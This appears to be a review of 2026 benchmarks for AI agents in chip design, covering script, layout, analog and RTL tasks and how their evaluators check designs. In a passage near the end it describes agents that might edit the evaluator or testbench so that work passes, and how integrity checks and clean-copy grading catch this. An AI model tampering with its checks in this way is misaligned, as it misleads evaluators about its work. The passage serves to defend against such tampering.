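Li and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's 52 failed Innovus scripts and found that only four used the wrong command. They conclude that the failures are mostly syntax errors, such as writing the option `-report_dir` where Innovus expects `-outDir`. This clearly fits 15 scripts, where only an option or the format of a value was wrong. The largest group, 33 longer scripts, also includes some with missing or extra steps, and a missing step looks more like a gap in knowledge of the procedure than a syntax error.

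The order of the top models on the knowledge questions means little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 82.6% when it marked the answers itself. When three senior engineers marked the answers, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, 80.2% to 79.4%.

The same research group also developed OpenLayout, a harness for layout work with its own benchmark, OpenLayout-Bench. The harness gives the model "skill packs", collections of working scripts and advice that engineers wrote for a particular tool and manufacturing process. Half of the benchmark's tasks are single steps, such as loading a cell library or setting timing margins, and half are complete flows. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own solved 18.9% of the tasks for one of the two place-and-route tools. It solved 60.0% when it could search the tool manuals and 80.0% inside the harness.

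The paper's headline result is a rise from 18.9% to 84.4%, but the first figure is pass@1 and the second is pass@5. At pass@1, the rise is from 18.9% to 80.0%. That is still a very large gain, though some of it may come from overlap between the tasks and the skill packs, since the same group prepared both. The grading can also be strict. The one task that the paper prints in full accepts only an exact match with the reference commands, so an equivalent script might fail.

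### Repairs after a tool run

Layout tools often leave a few problems that engineers then fix by hand. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PostEDA-Bench around this kind of repair. Its 145 tasks use ASAP7, an academic process kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process.

In the DRC tasks, the agent receives a layout and a list of rule violations with their coordinates. It edits the shapes and submits a new GDS file. The task counts as solved if a final DRC finds no violations. This criterion doesn't include LVS, so an edit that removed a violation by breaking a connection would apparently count as a success.

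In the PPA (power, performance and area) tasks, the agent receives an OpenROAD project that misses its targets. One sample task sets a maximum clock period of 210.0 picoseconds for a design that reaches 212.2. The agent may change tool settings, timing constraints or the RTL. The evaluator checks every target and runs a testbench to see whether the circuit behaves as before.

The table gives the best success rate in each part, and the median success rate of the eight models when run in ReAct, a simple harness that alternates reasoning with tool calls.

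| Part | Task | Best result | Median model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC-Essential | Repair artificial violations | 85.50%, Gemini 3 Flash in ReAct | 69.8% |
| DRC-Reasoning | Repair violations left by real tool runs | 36.66%, Gemini 3 Flash in ReAct | 24.0% |
| PPA-Mono | Reach one target | 64.56%, Gemma 4 31B in ReAct | 39.4% |
| PPA-Multi | Reach two or three targets together | 20.00%, Qwen3.5-122B in ORFS-agent | 7.0% |

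Liu and colleagues drew or inserted the artificial violations, and a single edit fixes each of them. The real violations remained after the tools' own repair steps, and an engineer needed up to eight edits to remove them. Agents had an adaptive cap of eight actions on DRC tasks, which may have been too few for the longest repairs. The drop from 85% to 37% therefore probably reflects the cap as well as the difficulty.

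For PPA-Multi, Liu and colleagues tried many combinations of tool settings. They took their targets from results that no other combination beat on one measure without being worse on another. Every target is therefore reachable, but rarely by improving one measure at a time. Several models worked this way, and in fixing one measure they made another, previously acceptable one unacceptable. ORFS-agent, which adds a statistical search over the settings, raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5's from 11.5% to 5% and Gemma's from 11% to 1.25%.

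Skill at one kind of repair also did not carry over to the other. DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed 71% of the artificial DRC tasks but reached 1.14% of the single PPA targets. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the differences between the parts are more useful than the absolute scores.

### Complete flows from netlist or RTL

PDAGENT-BENCH and OpenLayout-Bench use the same ten designs for their complete flows. The designs range from an elevator controller with 176 cells to a version of Nvidia's NVDLA accelerator with 1.48 million. The agent receives a synthesized netlist, a clock period and a target for how densely to fill the chip, and must produce a routed layout in TSMC's 28-nanometre process. After each stage, the evaluators record the number of DRC violations and the worst slack, the time to spare on the slowest signal path. Slack is negative when the circuit is too slow for its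 clock.

With the skill packs, the agent completed routing and post-route optimization on all ten designs. Six finished with no DRC violations and no negative slack. The three largest designs still had 19, 85 and 125 violations, and a small serial-port controller missed its clock period by 0.09 nanoseconds. Neither benchmark runs LVS, so even the six clean layouts may not match their netlists.

An agent that could search manuals but had no skill packs did far worse. It set up the tool correctly for three of the ten designs, produced a valid floorplan for three, and never completed a working power grid.

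It is unclear which model achieved the good results. *PDAGENT-BENCH* credits GPT-5-mini and *OpenLayout* credits Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both papers print the same table of flow results, down to the third decimal of the slack, and their token totals agree after rounding. Two models would not produce ten identical layouts by chance, so at least one paper probably credits the wrong model. The results are evidence about the skill packs, but should not be used as evidence about either model.

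*Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts a step earlier, with RTL. The agents had to synthesize PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, lay it out with commercial tools, and then make the late corrections known as engineering change orders. In July 2026, Deng and colleagues compared three agent architectures and four models on this one design, with two timing targets. They graded the final design's quality and recorded which stages each agent completed. They also calculated Token ROI, a measure of cost-efficiency, which differed by up to 141 times between agents that had got about equally far.

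Giving the agents domain-specific skills improved their understanding of individual steps but did not make them finish the flow reliably. Many physical design failures occurred because the agent's commands did not match the tool, especially Tcl commands that depend on the tool's version or running mode. For example, an agent can stop the flow by writing a command that was correct in an older release or that works only in an interactive session.

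In *PDAGENT-BENCH*, by contrast, Li and colleagues describe the differences between tool versions as minimal, because their scripts also ran on releases from 2018 and 2020. The two findings are compatible, because Li and colleagues checked scripts that engineers had already made to work, while an agent that writes its own commands draws on examples from many versions at once. This difference between working scripts and newly written commands may also explain why skills were enough in one study and not in the other. The skill packs contain complete scripts for the exact tool and process in the test, which the agent can run unchanged. A team with such a library should expect better results than a team that gives its agent only documentation.

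### Why command scores do not predict finished flows

Small error rates compound over a long flow. The ten-design table records eight stages. If each stage needed one correct script and the agent had no second try, an agent that gets 90% of scripts right would finish 0.9⁸ = 43% of its flows. An agent with GPT-5.5's 42.2% success rate on Innovus scripts would finish about one in a thousand.

In practice, the tool reports most errors and the agent can try again. The ten flows went through routing with a model that, without help, gets fewer than a fifth of the Innovus scripts right. The two papers name the model differently, but this is true of either one. Its poor knowledge of commands mattered little because the skill packs supplied most of them. A command score can therefore greatly understate what an agent with a good library can do.

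It can also be too optimistic, because a flow can go wrong without a single faulty command. The serial-port controller had 1.59 nanoseconds to spare after its clock tree was built, but it was 0.445 nanoseconds too slow after routing, and the final optimization recovered only part of this. Its cells filled 85% of the available area, more than in any of the other nine designs, which may have left too little room for the wires. None of the single-command tasks test whether an agent can fix such a problem, which requires suspecting a decision from several stages earlier, rerunning the stages in between, and checking that the change has not made something else worse.

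### From specification to layout

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) gives the agent even more of the work. In each of its 24 digital and 9 analog tasks, the agent gets only a specification. For a digital circuit, it chooses the architecture, writes the design and produces the layout. For an analog circuit, it also picks the arrangement of transistors and their sizes. Independent evaluators then run functional tests and physical checks on the submission. They analyse the timing and power of the finished digital layouts, and simulate the analog ones with the resistance and capacitance of their wires included.

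Six agents made 396 runs, which works out to two per agent on each task. Of the final submissions, 25.0% of the digital designs (about 72 of 288) and 35.2% of the analog designs (about 38 of 108) qualified. These rates are averages over all six agents, so the best agent's rates may be well above them. The higher analog rate does not show that analog design is easier for agents, because the digital and analog tasks have different requirements.

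Wong describes three difficulties behind the failures. Agents did not account for how one stage affects another, failed to repair faults they had already diagnosed, and lost working designs while trying to improve them. A harness could prevent the loss of working designs by saving every version that passes the agent's own checks and submitting the best one. IC-Atlas also has a measure, Optimization Trajectory Quality, that rewards agents for keeping designs valid while they optimize.

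The best agent scored 16.6% on Build-A-Chip-Bench, a benchmark from ChipAgents and Nvidia. According to its announcement, the benchmark covers the path from a workload specification, which describes the computation the chip should perform, to GDS. The report by 华尔街见闻 doesn't explain whether the score is the share of designs that passed or an average with partial credit. The agent could have finished about one chip in six, or it could have completed the early stages of every chip and finished none.

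### Analog circuits and custom layout

Analog designers first choose a circuit and its transistor sizes, then draw the layout. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), by the Analog Design Bench Team, covers only the first step. Seventeen chip designers contributed its 50 tasks, which range from a five-transistor amplifier to analog-to-digital converters. The agent receives the electrical requirements and submits a netlist. Hidden tests then simulate the netlist under many conditions. Each task has between 11 and 2,083 checks, and failing any one of them fails the attempt.

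The team ran 15 combinations of model, effort setting and harness three times on each task, with two hours per attempt. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 78.0% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5 passed 69.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex passed 68.0%. The median combination passed 32.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most tasks at least once, 48 of the 50 compared with 45 for Fable 5, but it was less consistent. It solved only 18 tasks in all three attempts, while Fable 5 solved 32.

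Of the 1,388 failed attempts, 98.3% produced a legal circuit that did not meet its electrical requirements. The team concludes that syntax is no longer the main obstacle. But this category is broad, and includes both circuits that would not simulate and circuits that narrowly missed a single limit. In one recorded run, the agent lost a working design, as also happened in IC-Atlas. It had an amplifier that met every requirement 182 minutes into an extended six-hour run, but it kept editing, and its last version produced 317.7 microvolts of noise against a limit of 300. The test verdict was hidden, so the agent could not know that it had already passed.

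Extending the runs from two to six hours also raised the pass rates of five combinations by 14 to 20 percentage points. As with the skill packs, specific help raised scores much more than general guidance. General written advice on analog design made little difference at six hours, but a matching circuit diagram without transistor sizes raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 18.7 points.

In *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a fixed netlist, including the size of every transistor, and has to draw the layout and submit it as GDS. The 165 tasks cover 13 process design kits, from 3 to 180 nanometres. The 92 public tasks come from open-source repositories, and the 73 private ones from designs that companies or researchers had already prepared for manufacture.

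A layout must pass DRC, LVS and functional simulations that include the effects of its wires. If it fails any of them, it scores zero. Otherwise its score is

S = 100 · c₁^w₁ · c₂^w₂ · …

where each c is a credit between 0 and 1 for one property, such as area or bandwidth, and the weights w add up to 1. In one amplifier task, area has a weight of 0.25 and a target of 240 square micrometres. GPT-6.1 Terra submitted a layout of 306 square micrometres, for an area credit of 0.78. This multiplies the score by 0.78^0.25 = 0.94, so being 28% too large costs about 6 points, while one rule violation costs all 100.

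Seven models with different effort settings were tested in their developers' own harnesses on 21 public and 19 private tasks. Average scores on the public tasks ranged from 4.22 to 80.26, and GPT-6 Astra at medium effort came first. On the private tasks they ranged from 1.43 to 67.01, with GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort first and GPT-6 Astra almost level at 66.92. The public circuits may have been in the models' training data, but the lower scores on the private tasks are not evidence of memorization, because those tasks also use commercial tools and include much smaller processes.

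Li and colleagues report that more reasoning effort did not consistently help, and that GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 80.26 to 77.23 when they raised its effort from medium to high. With 21 tasks, a single failed layout can lower the average by up to 4.8 points, so this drop may come from one failure.

In the amplifier task, five of seven high-effort submissions were valid and scored between 70 and 96. GLM-5.3 Flash failed DRC and LVS. GPT-6 Luna passed both, but the tool could not extract the wires' resistance and capacitance from its layout. The valid attempts involved trade-offs. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra added contacts that cut interference from neighbouring circuits from 1.31 millivolts to 37 microvolts. The contacts made the layout larger, but the model then compacted it to below its original size.

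*AnalogLayoutWorld* (Li, Chen, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar task on 40 circuits, all in SKY130, an open 130-nanometre process. Each agent made three attempts per circuit, with a three-hour limit on each attempt. Across 13 combinations of model and harness, 91.1% of attempts produced a GDS file, but only 21.3% met all the requirements. The median combination had a success rate of 14.2%, compared with 70.8% for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Larger circuits were generally harder. GPT-6 Astra never reached the time limit, but some agents did, including GLM-5.3 Flash in 51 of its 120 attempts.

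An accepted layout can still be unfit for manufacture. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash submitted a voltage regulator that passed DRC, LVS and every simulation, but its 30 mA output current had to pass through ten small vertical connections that can safely carry only 4.8 mA in total. The design needed at least 63 connections. It still scored 0.84 out of 1 because this fault affected only a small part of the engineering quality mark.

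All these benchmarks measure unattended agents over a few hours. Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, instead supervised Claude and GPT agents over tens of hours. The agents ran hundreds of rounds of simulation and checking, and took all three analog circuits to signoff. Three supervised successes do not establish a success rate, but they show that an agent that fails within two or three hours may still be able to complete the circuit with more time and supervision.

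### Benchmarks from companies that sell agents

Nova-Silicon, a Shanghai company, made both AnalogLayoutWorld and Novara, the agent that ranks first on it. According to 机器之心's *自研Agent两场实测均分超过GPT-6，NovaSilicon首提CDK，Fabless之后是Designless？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, the company's engineers use its own agents to turn customers' specifications into layouts. The article presents Novara's lead over GPT-6 Astra as evidence for this approach. It also cites a floorplanning test, again run by Nova-Silicon, in which another of the company's agents scored about 1.9 times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

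Novara's lead over GPT-6 Astra on AnalogLayoutWorld is smaller than it looks from their headline scores of 0.815 and 0.748. Novara met all the requirements in 72.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 70.8%, a difference of two attempts out of 120. But GPT-6 Astra passed the full set of simulations more often, 82.5% to 75.0%. Novara's advantage came from rules on the shape and quality of a layout, which Nova-Silicon designed in consultation with analog layout engineers. In one task, all three of GPT-6 Astra's oscillators passed DRC, LVS and simulation but scored only 0.3 each, because they were more than 22 times as long as they were wide and the limit was 4. Engineers have good reason to avoid such shapes, since long strips are hard to fit next to other circuits. But a company that knows the grading rules can build its agent around them. *AnalogLayoutWorld* also gives no figures for Novara's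 token use or tool calls.

Build-A-Chip-Bench has a similar conflict of interest, because its maker, ChipAgents, sells chip-design agents. ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, declined to say whether Nvidia is an investor or a customer, according to 华尔街见闻. PDAGENT-BENCH comes mostly from universities, but one author works at Nvidia. On the ChipAgents and Nova-Silicon benchmarks, a result for another company's agent is more convincing than a result for the maker's own agent. A result repeated by an outside group would be more convincing still.

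### Reading the success rates

The 78.0% on analog circuit design is not directly comparable with the 25.0% for digital designs in IC-Atlas. The first figure is for the best agent and covers only a netlist, while the second is an average of six agents and requires a finished layout. Even within one benchmark, the success rate depends on which checks count. Of GPT-6 Astra's 120 layouts in AnalogLayoutWorld, 98.3% passed LVS, 82.5% passed simulation and 70.8% met the full requirements.

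The benchmarks also differ in the feedback they give. In ICLayout-Bench, the agent can run the complete evaluation on its layout as often as time allows before it submits. The Analog Design Bench Team publishes the requirements but hides the tests, so an agent has to write its own. An agent that tests its own work poorly would lose much more on the second benchmark, even if it designed equally well on both.

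| Benchmark | Agent starts with | Agent submits | Highest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDAGENT-BENCH, scripts | A request for one step | Tcl commands | 45.5% for IC Compiler II, GPT-5.5, one try without tools, 2026 |
| OpenLayout-Bench, single steps | A request for one step | Tcl commands | 84.1% for one of two tools, OpenLayout with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one try, 2026 |
| Both, complete flows | A netlist | A routed layout | 6 of 10 designs clean, without LVS, model uncertain, 2026 |
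| PostEDA-Bench | A layout or project with faults | The corrected version | 36.66% on real DRC violations, ReAct with Gemini 3 Flash, 2026 |
| IC-Atlas | A specification | A finished layout | 25.0% digital and 35.2% analog, average of six agents, November 2026 |
| Build-A-Chip-Bench | A workload specification | GDS | 16.6%, agent running on Claude Fable 5.1, October 2026 |
| Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench | Electrical requirements | A netlist | 78.0%, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, two hours, September 2026 |
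| ICLayout-Bench | A netlist with transistor sizes | GDS | Score of 80.26 on public tasks, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 |
| AnalogLayoutWorld | A netlist with transistor sizes | GDS | 72.5%, Novara; 70.8%, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 |

To compare two agents, an evaluator has to run both on the same benchmark, with the same budget and access to feedback. The script tasks of PDAGENT-BENCH are enough to evaluate an assistant that writes scripts under an engineer's supervision, ideally with the team's own documentation available to the agent. PostEDA-Bench suits an agent that will fix problems left by an existing flow, provided the evaluator adds an LVS check to the DRC tasks and ignores the scores on artificial violations.

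IC-Atlas is the best fit for an agent that will produce digital layouts unattended, because its evaluators test the finished design's function as well as its geometry. For analog layout, ICLayout-Bench is the better first choice because it covers a wider range of processes than AnalogLayoutWorld and its paper doesn't promote an agent of its own. AnalogLayoutWorld is a useful second test if its users report the pass rates for DRC, LVS and simulation alongside the total score.

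## Testing whether a submitted design is correct

The success rates so far all depend on the checks a design had to pass, which range from a compiler run to a formal proof. Weak checks let broken designs count as successes, and readers can't tell this from the score. An evaluator therefore has to choose checks that catch the likely errors, and then test those checks.

### What each check can miss

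The table lists six common checks, roughly in the order in which evaluators run them.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | The code obeys the rules of the language | A counter that counts down instead of up |
| Simulates | The design runs together with a testbench | Any wrong output, if nothing compares it with the expected value |
| Passes public tests | The outputs are right in cases the agent could see | Code that simply stores the answers to those cases |
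| Passes held-out tests | The outputs are right in cases the agent could not see | Errors that need a rare sequence of events |
| Is equivalent to a reference | The design behaves like the reference for all inputs, sometimes only up to a set number of clock cycles | Errors that the reference shares |
| Synthesizes | A tool can turn the code into logic cells | Almost any error in what the circuit does |

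*Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in code from three small, older models. In traffic-light controllers, the models left out the default branch, which covers state codes that the design doesn't use. The testbench never put the circuit into such a state, so the code passed simulation, but it then failed synthesis. In a sequence detector, the output came one clock cycle early, an error that simple test inputs can miss. A turnstile controller left the turnstile unlocked after someone had pushed through, and an equivalence check confirmed that the controller's states did not match the reference.

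An evaluator needs both simulation and synthesis. Synthesis often comes last, but it is not a stricter test of function than simulation. In the final experiment by Chakravertty and colleagues, 66.7% of 450 runs produced code that synthesized, but only 51.8% passed simulation.

### Staged checks in GRADE-RTL

Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE-RTL*, split the early checks more finely. They gave nine models the specifications of ten public circuits, including an AES encryption core and a small RISC-V processor. Each design went through five stages:

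1. The port signature check compares the module's inputs and outputs with the specification.
2. Compilation checks the syntax.
3. Elaboration assembles the full design and fails if a submodule is missing or a parameter doesn't fit.
4. Module completeness looks for placeholders, unfinished logic and outputs that nothing drives.
5. Functional equivalence compares the design with a trusted reference.

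A model had up to three attempts per circuit and received a short message about the earliest failure. The table counts results by the stage at which the model's best attempt failed.

| First failed stage | Five models specialized in RTL | Four general models |
|---|---|---|
| Port signature | 27 | 0 |
| Compilation | 10 | 0 |
| Elaboration | 4 | 13 |
| Module completeness | 2 | 13 |
| Functional equivalence | 4 | 0 |
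| Passed all five | 3 of 50 | 14 of 40 |

A benchmark that checked only whether designs compile would have given the general models (listed as Gemini, DeepSeek, GPT-5 and Claude) a perfect score, but only 35% of their designs were correct. All 26 incorrect designs had missing or unfinished parts. Every design these models completed matched its reference.

A model's code can be unfinished because it hit the output token limit, which has little to do with design skill. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) first limited seven models to 4,096 output tokens, and three of them used up the limit and returned no usable code on up to 22 of 60 tasks. Raising the limit to 16,384 moved one model from fifth place to first, although a few other conditions also changed between the runs. There is no evidence that truncation caused the failures in GRADE-RTL, but an evaluator who sees many incomplete modules should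 rule it out before blaming design skill.

### How equivalence checking works

Simulation tries selected inputs. Equivalence checking instead tries to prove that no input exists for which two designs behave differently. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for writing RTL, uses it as its main test of correctness. The method has three steps:

1. The tool loads the submitted design and the reference and converts both into the same internal form.
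2. It connects both designs to the same inputs and adds gates that compare their outputs. The combined circuit, called a miter, outputs 1 whenever the two designs disagree.
3. A solver searches for inputs that make the miter output 1. Any it finds are a counterexample, which an engineer can replay in simulation. If the solver proves that there are none, the designs are equivalent.

Circuits with memory complicate the third step because an error may appear only after many clock cycles. Suppose a submitted 8-bit counter works up to 199 and then jumps back to zero. A search limited to the first 20 cycles after reset misses the error. Induction can cover the later cycles. The tool assumes that the two designs have agreed for several cycles, starting from any stored value, and tries to prove that they agree in the next one. This proof fails for the faulty counter because the designs disagree right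 after 199. However, induction can also fail for a correct design, since the tool may start from a combination of stored values that the circuit can never reach.

The method becomes infeasible as a design stores more data. The counter has 256 possible states, but a circuit with 100 stored bits has about 10³⁰. Solvers avoid visiting every state, but Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, warn that proofs for complex designs can run out of time or end without an answer. Evaluators therefore set limits. On tasks where an agent must improve a design without changing its behaviour, Bhadra uses an induction depth of 20 cycles and a 60-second limit. Susan and colleagues count a timeout as a failure, which avoids false passes but can reject a correct design that is hard to analyse.

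A plain equivalence check also compares the designs cycle by cycle, so it would reject a multiplier that delivers the right product one cycle later than the reference, even if the specification allows the delay.

The biggest practical obstacle is that a team designing a new circuit has no reference to check it against. *NoTB* (2026) works without one by collecting designs from several models and grouping those that a formal tool proves equivalent. Agreement between independently written designs is some evidence that they are correct, but designs based on the same misreading of an ambiguous specification will also agree.

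### AIChipBench: hardware for a language model

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest experiment on held-out testing, in which agents were asked to write the RTL for language-model decoders. A decoder reads one token (a word or part of a word) at each step, scores every possible next token, and stores intermediate values that later steps reuse. The agents built integer-arithmetic versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2.

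An equivalence proof is infeasible for hardware of this size. The reference design for the smallest official Qwen3.5 model in the test (0.8 billion parameters) needs about 31.5 million clock cycles per token, so a 20-cycle proof would cover only the very start of the first token.

Wang and colleagues instead wrote an integer oracle, a program that computes the exact outputs and stored values after every decoding step. It specifies every detail of the arithmetic. For example, when the hardware divides by 256, it must round a result halfway between two integers to the even one, so 128 becomes 0 and 384 becomes 2. The grader can therefore require the values to match exactly at each transaction, when the hardware accepts a transfer and stores its result. The designer chooses the timing between transactions, so a slower design can still pass, which a plain equivalence check would not allow.

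In the task for the 0.8-billion-parameter model, the agent receives a working accelerator of 16,308 lines and has to adapt it. It may use 12 hours, 420 tool calls and 260,000 output tokens. It can query the oracle but not read its code, and it can run 3,120 public tests. When it submits, the evaluator freezes the RTL, records a hash (a digital fingerprint) of it, and grades it in a separate clean copy. The design must pass five gates:

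- The integrity check confirms that the agent has not changed any protected files.
- The public tests run again, with checks of the stored values even if the agent saw only outputs.
- The held-out tests use new weights and token sequences, and also resets in the middle of a run and delayed memory responses.
- Synthesis confirms that a tool can build the circuit.
- Local checks test five safety rules on a reduced version of the controller for 32 clock cycles. One rule is that the hardware stores the result of an accepted request only once. The two smallest tasks skip this gate.

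Failing any gate means rejection, and the agent never learns the held-out results. Some held-out tests are direct variations of public ones:

| What the test covers | Public version | Held-out version |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Positive values halfway between integers | Negative values halfway between integers |
| Reset | Before the first sequence | After another sequence has already run |
| Memory | Always ready | Delays of one to three cycles |
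| Cache | Starts at position zero | Starts at a later position |

Four models made 472 attempts each across twelve tasks, all in a harness called MathCode. GPT-5.6 Sol had 61.2% of its attempts accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 55.9%, GPT-6 Astra 49.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 48.3%, averaged over the tasks. About a quarter of all attempts ran into a limit before the agent submitted anything. For the four decoders that came in two versions of the task, the agents succeeded in 408 of 704 attempts when they started from a working accelerator. Without one, they succeeded in 239 of 704, despite larger budgets. (A second track, on speeding up a correct design, belongs with the measurement of timing and area.)

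### An error that stays hidden for four steps

Wang and colleagues built a tiny decoder, with four possible tokens and an eight-entry cache, to show why the grader checks stored values.

Its modules pass data with a handshake. The sender signals that its data is valid, the receiver signals that it is ready, and the transfer happens only in a clock cycle when both signals are on. The faulty decoder writes to its cache in every cycle when its output is valid, including those it spends waiting for the receiver. At transaction 2 the receiver is busy for two cycles, so the decoder stores the same entry three times. The cache's entry count is now 4, but the correct count from the oracle is 2.

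| Transaction | Stored values | Scores | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 to 4 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

At transaction 5, the scores of the four tokens should be 13, 12, −6 and −6, but the faulty decoder computes 12, 12, −6 and −5. The first two tokens tie, but the decoder still happens to choose the right one. A test that compared only the chosen tokens over five steps would pass this design.

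Output tests can also make an incomplete repair look finished. In one version, the researchers corrected the writing of cache entries but not the count. Every output in the public tests was right, but the stored values were still wrong and the design failed four of five held-out cases. The complete repair changes one line so that the decoder updates its cache only when the receiver accepts the output.

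### How more specific feedback helps

In a separate study, Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback from the public tests. For each kind, the four agents worked on three of the tasks, with 32 versions of each task, for a total of 384 attempts.

| Feedback from a failed test | Accepted | Agent-hours per accepted design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs only | 144 of 384 | 13.4 |
| Also whether any stored value is wrong | 208 of 384 | 9.3 |
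| The first wrong stored value, its location and the expected value | 295 of 384 | 6.5 |

Every agent did better on every task with the most specific feedback than with output-only feedback, by 25 to 47 percentage points. The specific feedback helped agents more with repairing errors than with finding them. When agents knew only that some stored value was wrong, they found the error in 142 of 169 attempts and repaired it in 87. When they knew which value was wrong, they found it in 151 of 166 and repaired it in 123.

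Only 219 of the output-only agents' designs passed all the tests those agents could see. Even if the grader had accepted all 219, the total would have been well below 295, so the grader's checks on stored values, which these agents never saw, cannot explain the whole difference.

This is stronger evidence for detailed feedback than the Phoenix-bench experiment, in which agents saw the log of the tests that graded them. Here the held-out tests stayed hidden, so the agents could not fit their designs to them. The benefit depends on an oracle that specifies the stored values. A team that already writes reference models for verification could provide similar feedback, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps as much on other kinds of hardware.

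### Designs that passed the tests and were still wrong

On AIChipBench's twelve main tasks, 148 designs passed every public test but failed another gate, usually the held-out tests. The evaluator accepted 1,016 designs. With the public tests alone, it would have accepted 1,164, about one in eight of them faulty.

Wang and colleagues then retested 144 of the frozen designs, including 69 that the evaluator had accepted. Each design decoded 32 new sequences, eight under each of four conditions. Of the 69 accepted designs, 45 made at least one error within 32 steps, the length their tasks required. The three reference designs made no errors, even over 256 steps, so the new tests did not cause the errors.

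Most of these designs were nearly right. Together, the designs failed 85 of 2,208 sequences, or 3.8%. Only 9 of the failures came from a new sequence alone, while 29 came with memory delays, 28 after a reset and 19 at a later cache position. That rate would be unacceptable in a finished chip, but it is a much smaller problem than "45 of 69 failed" suggests. The 65% also can't be taken as the failure rate for all accepted designs, because the paper does not document how the researchers chose the 144.

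It is surprising that the original held-out tests missed so much, since they included all four conditions. Two of the three decoders had 48 held-out cases per condition, or 192 in total, and a design that fails one sequence in 32 would have only a 0.2% chance of passing 192 similar ones. The tests probably missed these failures because most of their token sequences were shorter. All 69 designs were still exact after eight steps.

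Longer tests could also replace some of the checks on stored values. Within 32 steps, 17 of the 85 failing sequences had wrong stored values but correct outputs. A test that compared only outputs caught all 85 when it ran for 48 steps. An evaluator who can't see inside a design can therefore catch many of these errors by testing longer, as long as they eventually affect the output.

Test length also affects the score. In another experiment with one small decoder and a fixed budget, the acceptance rate fell from 87.5% when one step had to be right to 39.9% when sixteen steps did. Some of the drop reflects the extra work, because a 50% larger budget raised the sixteen-step rate to 58.7%.

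### Testing the evaluator with planted defects

Researchers can find out what their tests miss by planting known defects in a correct design and counting how many the tests catch. Wang and colleagues did this with 12 defects while developing AIChipBench and then with 48 others. They also included 56 correct designs, because tests that reject every design would catch every defect.

| Checks in use | Planted defects caught, of 48 |
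|---|---|
| Public tests | 3 |
| Public and held-out tests | 29 |
| The same, plus synthesis | 34 |
| All five gates | 43 |

The full evaluator accepted all 56 correct designs and caught 90% of the defects. The five it missed were a wiring error, a reset error, a synthesis problem and two violations of local safety rules. Grading took about 91 seconds per design, compared with 21 minutes for one accepted design of the 0.8-billion-parameter decoder, so the defects were probably in smaller circuits. The evaluator may catch a smaller share of defects in a full decoder.

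Planted defects show which errors an evaluator can catch, but not how often agents make them. The public tests caught only 3 of the 48 planted defects but did much better on real submissions. On five of the main tasks, the public tests rejected 78 of 360 designs, and the held-out tests rejected 36 more.

One of the 12 development defects was an edit to the evaluator. The submission passed the public tests, the held-out tests and synthesis, and only the integrity check caught it. Grading in a clean copy stops such an edit from changing the result, and comparing file hashes reveals that it happened. The evaluator also has to keep the held-out tests out of the agent's workspace, because comparing hashes can't detect that an agent has read a file. Bhadra disqualifies any agent that changes the testbench, the formal properties, the timing constraints, the task description or the original design.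 An agent could change these files to make a task easier instead of solving it.

Bhadra also used planted defects to test RTLLM's testbenches, on which agents score above 95%. The method, called mutation testing, makes small changes to a correct design, such as reversing a comparison, and measures the share that the testbench catches. Of the 46 RTLLM testbenches that could be tested this way, 72% caught fewer than 95% of the changes. Three caught nothing, and two of these missed even an inverted main output. Some designs that pass RTLLM may therefore be broken.

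The 95% threshold is hard to meet, partly because some changes don't affect a circuit's behaviour, so no test can catch them. Bhadra first reported that all 60 testbenches in the *GateTruth* suite met it, but corrected this to 46 after finding, among other problems, a faulty method of excluding these changes. *HardSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for secure hardware code, keeps a task if its tests catch at least half of the planted defects, and the reported average is 70.2%.

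Outsiders can't run such an audit on CVDP, because it requires planting defects in a correct design and NVIDIA keeps the reference solutions private so that models can't train on them. NVIDIA could run the audit itself and publish the share of planted defects that the tests catch.

### When the agent writes the testbench

Some agents produce testbenches instead of designs. A testbench can be wrong by passing a broken design (a false pass) or by rejecting a correct one.

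Coverage, a common measure, records how much of the design's code or behaviour the tests exercise, but not whether they would detect an error. A testbench that runs the 8-bit counter for 300 cycles and prints its values covers everything the counter does, but it would pass any counter because it doesn't compare those values to expected ones. *VeriBugBench* (2026) found a milder form of this problem in the real projects from which it takes its designs. Some of those projects' testbenches run a design successfully while many faults have no visible effect. The benchmark has a language model write additional test inputs and applies the same inputs to every faulty version of a design.

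AutoBench, a system described in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, grades a testbench in three stages, checking that it runs, passes a correct design, and rejects versions with planted bugs. The second stage catches testbenches that raise false alarms, for example by expecting an 8-bit counter to show 256 after 255. The third catches testbenches that pass faulty designs.

An evaluator should also test assertions by proving them on a correct reference design and checking that they fail on faulty versions. A formal tool can prove a useless assertion, such as one whose condition never occurs. If an agent derives its assertions from a faulty design, it may also describe the fault as intended behaviour, and the tool will then prove those assertions.

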